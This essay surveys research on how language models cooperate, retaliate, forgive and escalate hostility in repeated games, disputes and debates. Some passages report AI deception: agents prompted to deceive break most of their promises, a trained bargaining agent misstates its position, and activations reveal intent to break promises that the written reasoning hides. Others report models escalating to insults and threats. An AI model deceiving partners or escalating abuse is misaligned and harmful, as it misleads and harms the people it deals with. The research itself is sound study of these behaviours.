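In the best-known early result, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected only once (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, circulated from 2023 and published in a journal in 2025). *Nicer than humans* (Fontana and colleagues, 2025) found more lenient models, which tolerated occasional defections. These models are now several generations old, but the differing results suggested that forgiveness might vary between models.

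Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, compared developers directly by entering models from OpenAI and Google in seven tournaments with ten classic strategies. A model from Anthropic joined the last one. Each tournament had 24 agents and five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Matches had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. A single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so it raises the total score on average when the chance of another round is below two thirds. Steady cooperation with tit-for-tat therefore makes sense when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75. Even at 10 per cent, matches lasted only about nine rounds on average. The generous tit-for-tat in these tournaments forgave one defection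 in ten, so matches often ended before it forgave any.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated widely and did very badly against hostile opponents. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after exploiting a partner or being exploited, and it still did better than OpenAI's model when the two competed. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small models, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and the finding about Claude comes from just one tournament.

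In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models performed about as well as the best classical strategies, or better. Like successful strategies, they opened with cooperation, retaliated, and forgave some defections. However, the prompt named the game, so the models may have drawn on well-known advice about how to win it.

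Singh and colleagues also switched the opponent's strategy partway through a game and compared the models with ten people, but their results for this comparison are too inconsistent to rely on. In their table, the best model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, yet elsewhere they describe the models as slower to adapt than people. They also write that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows 62 per cent cooperation for people and 67 per cent for the model.

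### The 2026 comparisons

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* provides the widest comparison, with 25 models from seven developers. It reports how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected, pooling several cooperation games. Some of the results are:

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
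| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The study classes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that play something like grim trigger. The data do not support such a sharp distinction, since GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. More importantly, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both never cooperate in the round after a partner defects. They differ only when a partner who once defected cooperates again, and the study's figures combine that case (DC) with ordinary mutual cooperation (CC). Low forgiveness could therefore mean either a lasting grudge or plain tit-for-tat.

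The reciprocating models rarely forgave. Even Claude's rate of 4.5 per cent is far below one third, and at that rate an accidental feud between two copies would last about 22 rounds. The models' true willingness to forgive may be higher, because one of the opponents always defects and forgiving it repeatedly would be pointless.

The models differ more clearly in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, when nobody could punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine, but in none in round ten. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a final round.

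The contrast that Payne and Alloui-Cros found between ruthless Gemini models and trusting OpenAI models also partly reversed within a year or so. OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, although part of that drop may reflect model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

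Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write strategies instead of playing the games themselves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. Populations of 12 agents with these attitudes competed, and successful attitudes spread until only one remained. When populations started with equal numbers of each attitude and agents made no mistakes, cooperative agents won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Cooperation was most successful with GPT-5.4 Mini, where 70 per cent of runs ended in full cooperation.

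Zúñiga Bolívar then flipped 10 per cent of moves at random. The share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents rose in all twelve combinations, for example from 2 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. This is to be expected, since accidental defections damage partnerships that depend on reciprocity but do little harm to agents that defect anyway.

### Apologies and promises

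In the standard game, a player who has defected can make amends only by cooperating. In a game with more than two moves, the player can do more than that. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a game in which two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. If both produce 3.75 units, each earns about 28. If each maximises its own profit, both produce 5 and each earns 25. Two Gemini agents had settled on 3.75 when the experimenters made one of them produce 5.625, the most profitable output against a rival producing 3.75.

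The betrayed agent raised its output to 5, slightly above its most profitable level, giving up a little profit to punish its partner. The partner had exceeded the cooperative level by 1.875 and the betrayed agent exceeded it by 1.25, a gain of two thirds by the measure introduced earlier. The experimenters then cut the offender's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level of 3.75, and the betrayed agent immediately returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues call this cut an apology, although the offender only gave up profit and sent no message. They describe only one such run. The prompt they print for their other game includes instructions to match cooperative bids and punish exploitation. If the agents in this game had similar instructions, the retaliation was partly scripted.

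*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether words alone can repair cooperation. Copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long the game would last. The software flipped each intended move with 10 per cent probability, so an agent could not tell an accident from a betrayal. Each agent had one of three private personas: neutral, which maximised its own payoff; benevolent, which avoided deceiving or taking advantage of others; or deceptive, which misled others for its own benefit. Every pairing played 15 games in silence and 15 in which the agents exchanged a free, non-binding message each round.

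Two of the games between neutral agents show how messages can help end retaliation. In a game without messages, one agent defected in round six to probe its partner. After that, one agent would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and from round 20 both defected in every round. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One announced that it was defecting this time but hoped that both could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most rounds after that.

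Across all games, the neutral agents' chance of cooperating after mutual defection (the DD number in the four-number description) rose from 0.09 to 0.22 when they could talk (95 per cent confidence intervals 0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27). At 0.09, an agent stuck in mutual defection would wait about eleven rounds on average before trying to cooperate again, compared with four to five rounds at 0.22. Without messages, the neutral agents' play most resembled harsh variants of tit-for-tat, including one that answers each defection with two, while with messages it was closer to forgiving variants.

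Messages increased intended cooperation less, or not at all, among the other personas. The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in a surprisingly low 28 per cent of rounds without messages and in 33 per cent with them. The deceptive agents almost always defected in both conditions.

The difference was whether an agent's messages predicted its moves. Neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents 0 per cent, and deceptive agents 84 per cent. An honest agent's message removed about half a bit of uncertainty about its next move, while a deceptive agent's removed 0.02 bits. The maximum is one bit, since the agent chooses between two moves. Tirapongprasert and colleagues argue that credible messages let a partner treat an occasional defection as an accident, which makes forgiving it less risky.

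Whether communication helps honest agents also depends on whether they can refuse to cooperate with a liar, as they can in the two-player game. The study also included a four-player game in which each agent chose every round between harvesting shared apples and cleaning the orchard, which benefits everyone. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's score fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not withhold their cleaning from the deceiver without also withholding it from one another.

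These results all come from one fairly small model. The silent condition also added a sentence telling agents that they could not communicate in any way, which might have made them warier. Even so, the neutral agents' change is large compared with its margin of error, and the payoffs stayed the same.

### What a model tracks after a betrayal

The same three researchers examined the reasoning behind such feuds in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026). They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games against five fixed opponents, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and could see only the ten most recent rounds. The researchers cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and which move it would make. They recorded the probability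 of each answer to track the model's belief and decision through the trace. They also removed individual sentences to see which ones affected the rest of the trace.

Before choosing, the model usually reviewed the history, formed a hypothesis about the opponent and calculated the expected payoffs. Its belief about the opponent tended to settle before its choice of move. So when it responded to a defection, it was mostly working out what type of player would have defected.

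As mutual defections accumulated in games against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, and its own probability of defecting rose above one half. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds in which its final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had considered the correct one earlier in the same trace and then abandoned it. The model also expressed confusion less often as games went on, whether or not its belief about the opponent was correct.

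The mistake is partly reasonable, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect. Cooperating once would show whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. The test loses 1 point, but if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, it can lead to 3 points per round instead of 1. The model seldom ran this test. A feud can therefore continue even when neither player has a hostile aim, because each has concluded from the other's defections that cooperation is hopeless.

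The researchers also decoded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and found concepts such as exploitation and punishment where they were absent from the written reasoning. Similarly, in the communication experiment with Gemma, a simple classifier could not predict from a deceptive agent's private reasoning whether it would break a promise, but a classifier using its activations separated kept promises from broken ones perfectly. That test included only 25 rounds in which a deceptive agent had intended to cooperate, so the perfect score may not hold up in a larger sample.

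### How training changes the rule

A model's strategy in these games also depends on how its developers train it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first used ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model play each other and each copy becomes more likely to repeat the moves that raised its own score. They called the moves A and B to hide the nature of the game. Models from several families cooperated some of the time at first but gradually came to defect constantly. The method treats the partner as part of a fixed environment, so training rewards the immediate gain from defecting but doesn't account for how cooperating could change the partner's behaviour.

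Their alternative, Advantage Alignment or AdAlign, changes the signal that each move receives. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of a move is how much better it turned out than the average. Ordinary training strengthens agent 1's move in round *t* in proportion to its own advantage, *A*₁(*t*). AdAlign uses

*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* × *A*₂(*t*) × Σ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*),

where *A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage in that round, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The constant *β* sets the weight of the added term, and *γ* gives recent rounds more influence than distant ones.

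The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately, and its sign determines whether the agent learns to help its partner or withhold help. Suppose *β* and *γ* are both 1 and agent 1 has been doing badly, with a sum of −2. A move that benefits both players by 1 then receives 1 + (1 × −2) = −1, so training discourages it. If the sum is +2, the same move receives 3, and training encourages it.

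In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that Piche and colleagues trained with AdAlign averaged 2.96 points per round against each other, close to the 3 that steady cooperation yields. Agents trained without AdAlign's added term averaged 1.0. The AdAlign agents also defected against a constant defector, losing only the first round. In a bargaining game with messages, one agent answered a greedy proposal with a greedy one and resumed fair proposals after its partner did. Piche and colleagues describe this as tit-for-tat behaviour.

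They then trained new agents solely to beat a fixed opponent in the bargaining game. The agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which side had the stronger hand. The agent trained against an AdAlign agent learned to cooperate, because greed no longer benefited it.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and applying the method to Olmo with the settings used for Qwen ended in malformed output. Training also needs access to the partner's rewards, which a developer would not have for a competitor's agent. The training games had no randomly flipped moves, so an agent that has learned strict tit-for-tat could still fall into alternating retaliation after a single mistake. Piche and colleagues did not test for this.

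### How far the results depend on the prompt

Small changes in presentation may alter any of these findings. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* reports that two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with a plainly written persona, but in only 23.0 per cent when the same persona was presented in a more descriptive format. Changing the persona format shifted cooperation by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the framing of the game shifted it by 3 to 19 points, and changing the layout of the history usually had little effect.

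Changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two copies played each other, but by an average of only 27 points against fixed opponents. The effect was also smaller against fixed opponents for Claude and Gemini, but slightly larger for DeepSeek. Reciprocity probably explains why the effect was usually larger between copies. If a new format makes both copies slightly more likely to defect, each also responds to the other's extra defections, and the difference grows from round to round.

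The scale of the payoffs affects how often language models cooperate, even though multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game unchanged in theory. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five models at ten scales and in five languages, over 10,000 ten-round games. Depending on the scale, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44 to 68, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37 to 45. At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when prompted to be selfish than when prompted to be cooperative.

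Within every model, sensitivity to the scale differed by a factor of about two between languages. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward, so language itself may not be the cause. Han and colleagues also matched each game to the closest of four classic strategies, but 94.6 per cent of the games they labelled tit-for-tat did not fit any of the four exactly. A model's own previous move generally predicted its next one better than its partner's move did. Some apparent retaliation in a short game may therefore be a model repeating its own previous move.

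These effects are as large as many of the reported differences between developers, so a ranking of models by forgiveness under one prompt is weak evidence of how they would rank under another. Comparisons within one setup, such as between play with and without messages, are more reliable because most of the wording stays the same.

Less research has examined the design of the agent around the model. *The Butterfly Effect* varied how much agents remembered, but only in a separate social media simulation, where memory affected who interacted with whom for three of the four models. The reasoning traces suggest that memory could matter just as much in a feud. In the games that produced those traces, the model could no longer see any earlier cooperation after ten rounds of mutual defection. With the full history, it could have seen that its partner had cooperated before and so was not a player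 that always defects.

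## Hostile language answered with hostile language

Agents can escalate further in conversation than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a curt reply can lead to an insult and then a threat.

### Two influences on a model's tone

In the human text that models learn from, an insult often draws another insult. The linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, explain this habit with the Principle of (Im)politeness Reciprocity, which they first proposed in 2021. According to this principle, people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness of others to keep an exchange balanced. They feel they should return a warm greeting, and they may answer an insult with another to restore the balance. A model trained on such exchanges will tend to match the last speaker's tone.

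Developers then train the model in the opposite direction with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Raters mark down offensive language, so the model becomes politer.

This training does not erase what the model learned from human text. It usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. In theory, training then multiplies the original odds of a rude reply by a factor that depends on how badly raters would score that reply. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 1/100. If the original model was equally likely to answer one insult rudely or politely, odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent. If the original odds after a long quarrel were 19 to 1, they become 19 to 100, or about 16 per cent. Rudeness could therefore become more common during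 a quarrel even though training reduces the odds by the same factor throughout.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated 200 Reddit-style threads in two versions, which differed only in whether the first agent to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. The prompt for the later agents described an engaged user and did not mention hostility. A classifier scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o mini, a hostile first reply raised the average toxicity of the other agents' messages by 0.27 when they could see the whole thread, and by 0.17 when they saw only the message they were answering.

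The researchers also trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer its replies from the constructive version of a thread over those from the hostile version. In threads where agents relied on summaries of the conversation, this training cut the increase in toxicity by about half, from 0.13 to 0.06.

### Five disputes over parking

Tantucci and Culpeper tested ChatGPT on five real arguments over parking spaces, which people involved had filmed and posted on YouTube as examples of rude or nasty behaviour. At each step, the researchers gave ChatGPT the human argument so far and asked it for the most plausible response by one speaker to another, along with an explanation of that response. They then moved on to the next real turn, whatever ChatGPT had written.

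They scored every turn with the formula

(impolite constructions × 2) + impolite words + personalisation + scaled word count.

An impolite construction is a conventional pattern such as "you ought to be ashamed". Personalisation adds one point if the speaker addresses the target as "you". The word count is rescaled so that a turn of average length adds nothing to the score. Before this adjustment, "idiot" scores 3 and "you fucking idiot" scores 5.

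The length of a turn can make a large difference to its score. In one dispute, a man threatened to have a driver arrested, and she swore at him for taking pictures. His turn scored 4.9 and hers 2.5, although both earned 3 points for their wording. Almost all of the gap was because he spoke for longer.

The researchers drew each dispute as a network in which every turn is a circle, sized by its score, with an arrow to the turn it answers. ChatGPT's circles were generally smaller than the human ones. Many of its arrows were dashed, which marked implied impoliteness such as sarcasm. Bayesian regressions, which started from neutral assumptions about how ChatGPT would behave, gave these estimates:

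| Estimate per turn | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Impolite words | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Chance of implied impoliteness | 27% | 9% |

People were probably ruder, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The gap in the impoliteness score was 0.53, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.08 to 0.97.

Tantucci and Culpeper also compared how closely each reply matched the impoliteness of the turn before it. They found no clear difference between ChatGPT and people, and conclude that ChatGPT kept the same balance. The estimated difference was 0.10, with an interval of −0.44 to 0.65, so the true difference could be about half a point in either direction. ChatGPT's average score was also not close to the human average, which suggests that it did not match every human turn it answered.

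The formula, however, leaves out implied impoliteness, which ChatGPT tended to use. When one man threatened another with violence, the real reply was a string of swear words. ChatGPT instead suggested "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" It explained that sarcasm would mock the threat without escalating the conflict. But in earlier work by Culpeper, people tended to judge unconventional impoliteness, such as sarcasm, as worse than the conventional kind, other things being equal. The score may therefore understate how hostile ChatGPT's replies were.

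In both the human and the ChatGPT data, the reply after an implied insult tended to be less impolite. The ChatGPT result is hard to interpret because nobody in the films could respond to ChatGPT's sarcasm.

ChatGPT was sometimes ruder than the person it was imitating. In one dispute, a second driver had joined in with "Excuse me" and a polite request to move. ChatGPT instead had her tell the others to get a grip, and explained this as a bystander trying to calm things down.

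### Why ChatGPT became ruder

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, ChatGPT's impoliteness score rose by about 0.08 per turn (interval 0.01 to 0.14), or roughly one point every twelve or thirteen turns. Later replies included "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch someone's car. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the aims of being moral and being humanlike, in which the memory of the conversation gradually overrides the model's safeguards.

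A simpler explanation is that the human arguments also became ruder. A model that always returned the same share of the rudeness it received would show a rising score too. Longer replies would also raise the score, even if their wording was no harsher. The researchers could have tested whether the history itself makes ChatGPT ruder by presenting the same late insult with and without the quarrel that led to it.

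The prompt asked ChatGPT to predict the most plausible response by a particular person in a heated argument. A perfect prediction would have been as rude as the films, but ChatGPT's responses were mostly too polite. It sometimes asked whether the impolite material was for an academic project, and being assured that it was could have made ChatGPT more willing to write insults. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an earlier study by Quan and Chen (2025), in which users were rude to ChatGPT itself. It engaged less than usual but was not clearly rude in return.

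The experiment also covers only one model and five disputes of the same kind. According to Desmarais in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The company added that it had updated its default systems and made its models more reliable in long conversations. This makes the exact figures less relevant to current products, but it does not show how newer models would respond to the same disputes.

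### Personal attacks in political debates

Somewhat newer models also counterattack less often than people do. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) uses 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character. Five models each wrote five replies to every attack, first as an ordinary debater and then as the candidate under attack, with background from Wikipedia. The researchers sorted the replies into those that disputed the accusation, those that denied its relevance, and those that attacked the opponent's character in return. The human candidates counterattacked 32 per cent of the time.

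| Model | Counterattacks as an ordinary debater | Counterattacks as the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 24% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Average | 15% | 17% |

Gajewska and colleagues attribute the low rates to safety training, which they think makes models avoid even legitimate criticism of an opponent's character. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after training. The large differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter, whereas the candidate a model played changed the average by only two points.

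When the models counterattacked, they often used openly aggressive or toxic language. For example, Grok, playing Donald Trump, answered an accusation of embarrassing women by mocking a former Miss Universe's weight. So even when counterattacks are rare, some can be very harsh. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and one human expert classified the replies, and each model agreed only moderately well with the expert, so the classifications are imperfect.

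### Anger in a dispute over a jersey

In the parking and debate experiments, a model answered lines that people had already spoken. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) instead had two copies of a model argue with each other. The scenario comes from KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes between online volunteers. A buyer has ordered a $75 Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The buyer and seller have already insulted each other in reviews, and they must settle issues such as a refund, the reviews and an apology.

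The researchers compared 248 human dialogues with 250 from each of four models. A classifier rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1. The researchers then scaled each dialogue's length to 1 and calculated the area under its anger curve, which is close to the average anger per message. The table adds each model's published gap to the human mean.

| Participants | Anger | Average rounds | Dialogues ending in a walk-away |
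|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.472 | 8.3 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 11.6 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 7.3 | 0% |

All four models sounded angrier than people. Human disputes also varied more in how much anger they contained and how that anger changed over time, although GPT-4.1 came closer to this variation than the other models.

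Claude had the highest anger score and never walked away. Tone and outcome are usually more closely linked in human disputes. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), which also draws on KODIS, confirmed earlier findings that anger contributes to escalation between people.

A sample dialogue between two copies of Claude helps explain the discrepancy. The opening messages repeat the insults from the reviews and score above 0.9. Later, the buyer acknowledges that both sides feel hurt and offers to remove a review in return for an apology. The classifier still gives this message 0.83, perhaps because of the phrase "terrible names". The last scored message, an acceptance of the seller's offer, gets 0.10. The dialogue averages about 0.65, almost exactly Claude's overall figure. A dispute that ends in a deal can therefore still get a high average score because the scenario makes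 it start angrily.

The human volunteers read a similar story, so the angry scenario alone cannot explain why the models scored higher. The models may have acted it out more fully than the volunteers did, or repeated its insults more often. The prompts also gave each agent priorities, and agents pressed harder on higher-priority issues.

Assigned personalities probably explain less. Each prompt described the agent with fifteen adjectives, three for each of five broad personality traits, and the researchers chose the profiles to resemble those of the volunteers. They did not run the dispute without assigned personalities, so the study does not measure their effect directly. But *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same scenario, found little difference in overall strategy between personality types. One of the clearer effects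 was that more agreeable versions of Claude and GPT-4o mini responded competitively to non-competitive messages slightly less often.

The follow-up also looked at how agents responded to each other's moves. It counted threats, accusations and appeals to rules as competitive, and proposals and concessions as cooperative. Models returned cooperative moves more consistently than people did, while people returned more competitive ones. Among the models, GPT-4o mini became competitive more quickly, and Claude usually answered competitive moves with milder ones. So Claude could use angry language while making conciliatory moves, as in the sample dialogue.

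Part of this conciliation came from the follow-up's prompt, which instructed agents to offer a clear trade-off when they rejected a proposal and to change strategy when the other side refused an issue. A version without these instructions would better show what the models do on their own.

### When conversations become friendlier

Models can also match a pleasant tone. Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, paired agents with opposite moods and had them talk for 20 rounds. In one condition, both agents were excited, but one was very positive and the other very negative. Each of four small open models held ten such conversations with itself. A classifier rated how positive each message was on a five-point scale.

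| Model | Gap between the agents at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The agents converged in three of the models, at different speeds. Gemma's agents were close together by round eight, while Llama 3's stayed apart until near the end. With Llama 3.2, the negative agent moved towards the positive one. In one conversation, an agent opened by predicting disaster, then told its cheerful partner "I love that about you" in its next message. Mistral's agents stayed much further apart. But when Fazzi and colleagues paired a negative agent with a calm, neutral one, even Mistral's negative agent became more positive.

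This may be more because both agents drifted towards the models' usual tone than because one cheered up the other. The models had trouble sounding very negative, often scoring more than two points too high on the same scale. Some conversations also ended early, and the agents then repeated goodbyes for the remaining rounds, which would make their tone more alike whatever their moods had been. A bad mood also differs from hostility, since an agent can complain about its day without having a quarrel with its partner.

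Disagreement alone does not seem to make agents' language angry either. In one case study in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), two agents debated whether to delay a submission. The emotional tone stayed mostly neutral, even though one agent changed its position repeatedly. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents on Moltbook expressed less anger than people on Reddit.

### Matching without clear amplification

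These experiments show that models often match hostility to some degree, but not that they generally amplify it, which would mean a gain (*k*) above 1.

The threads that Wang and colleagues simulated give the most direct evidence on whether hostility grows. When agents could see the whole thread, toxicity averaged 0.27 above the constructive version, but the final message scored only 0.14. When each agent saw only the message it was answering, the average increase was 0.17 and the final message scored 0.02. Hostility seems to have faded along the thread, and faster when agents could no longer see the original attack. This fits the guard and prisoner conversations described earlier, where hostility usually stayed level or declined.

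Tantucci and Culpeper's results are harder to convert into a gain. Their score can be negative, so dividing one turn's score by another's would be meaningless. They could instead fit

reply's score = *a* + *b* × score of the turn it answers,

where *b* is the increase in the reply's score for each extra point of rudeness in the turn before it. A value below 1 would mean that ChatGPT dampened increases in rudeness, and a value above 1 would mean that it amplified them. The constant *a* captures any rudeness that does not depend on the previous turn. Their published regressions compare ChatGPT with people and track its score over time, but none estimates *b*.

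Hostility can also prolong an argument without escalating. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) repeated a set of simulated debates from *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025) with additional models and again found that debates took more rounds to reach agreement when an agent was toxic. The experiments measured who won and how long it took, but not whether the other agent also became toxic, so the debates could have lasted longer even if the level of hostility stayed constant.

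None of these experiments had two current models argue freely for dozens of turns without being told to be hostile or given an angry story to act out. That would be the clearest test of amplification, especially if researchers started the arguments at several levels of hostility and paired different models as well as copies of the same model. Averages could still miss rare escalation. In the threads where agents could see everything, about one in twenty messages after a hostile first reply scored 0.93 or higher for toxicity, so a few exchanges may have become much worse even though the typical one calmed down.

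## Punishment, gossip and the defence of a reputation

A quarrel between two agents can also change how other agents treat them. If agents learn that another agent has cheated a partner, they may refuse to work with it even though it never harmed them. Game theorists call this *indirect reciprocity*, which means treating others according to how they have treated third parties. It makes a good reputation valuable, which could give an agent a reason to defend its own.

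### How a reputation supports cooperation

The standard example is the donation game. A donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Both then move on to new partners, so the recipient never gets a chance to repay. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a version in which each agent alternates between giving and receiving. A donor that refuses saves *c*, but if the next donor learns of this and refuses in turn, it loses *b* one round later. Helping therefore pays when

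*γb* ≥ *c*, or *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*,

where *γ* is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. If helping costs 1 point and provides 4, it pays as long as the next round counts at least a quarter as much as this one.

This only works if someone observes the refusal and records it under a name that the donor cannot easily shed. The record must then reach agents that were not there, and they must believe it and act on it when they meet the donor. The donor also has to expect all this beforehand. Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents never help if only the donor and recipient know what happened. They also never help if everyone knows which round is the last, because refusing in that round goes unpunished, which removes the reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even when every condition holds, universal refusal remains stable, since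 a good reputation brings no help from agents that ignore reputations.

Refusing help is also the only punishment in this game, so a punisher can look like a wrongdoer. Suppose A refuses to help B, who has done nothing wrong. C then refuses to help A in response, and D later meets C. Whether D should help C depends on the rule D uses to judge C. Under *image scoring*, D considers only what C did, while under *standing*, D also considers whom C did it to.

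| Event | Under image scoring | Under standing |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses B, who is good | A becomes bad | A becomes bad |
| C refuses A | C becomes bad | C stays good |
| D meets C | D refuses and becomes bad | D helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, one offence can ruin the reputations of a series of agents that were only enforcing the rule. Standing prevents this but needs much more information. To judge C, D has to know that A was bad, which depends on whether B was good, and so on into the past. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of standing in its proofs that never restores a bad agent's reputation, so a single mistake has the same effect as it does against grim trigger.

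### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

CoopEval tests whether language models cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. It uses four social dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a pool that grows by half and pays everyone equally
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other player
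- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each player 10, but a player who keeps the returns gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing

Tewolde and colleagues added one mechanism at a time. With *repetition*, the same players meet again. With *reputation*, players change partners every round and see what their new partners did recently. In an extended version, they also see what those partners' earlier partners had done. With *mediation*, players can let a mediator choose their moves according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. With *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

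The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The prompt told each to maximise its own total points. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the table, 0 means the payoff when everyone defects and 1 means the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are rescaled from the published averages.

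| Mechanism | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, extended records | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

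Reputation helped a good deal in the trust game but not at all in the traveller's dilemma. In theory it should have worked in every game, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players if further rounds are likely enough.

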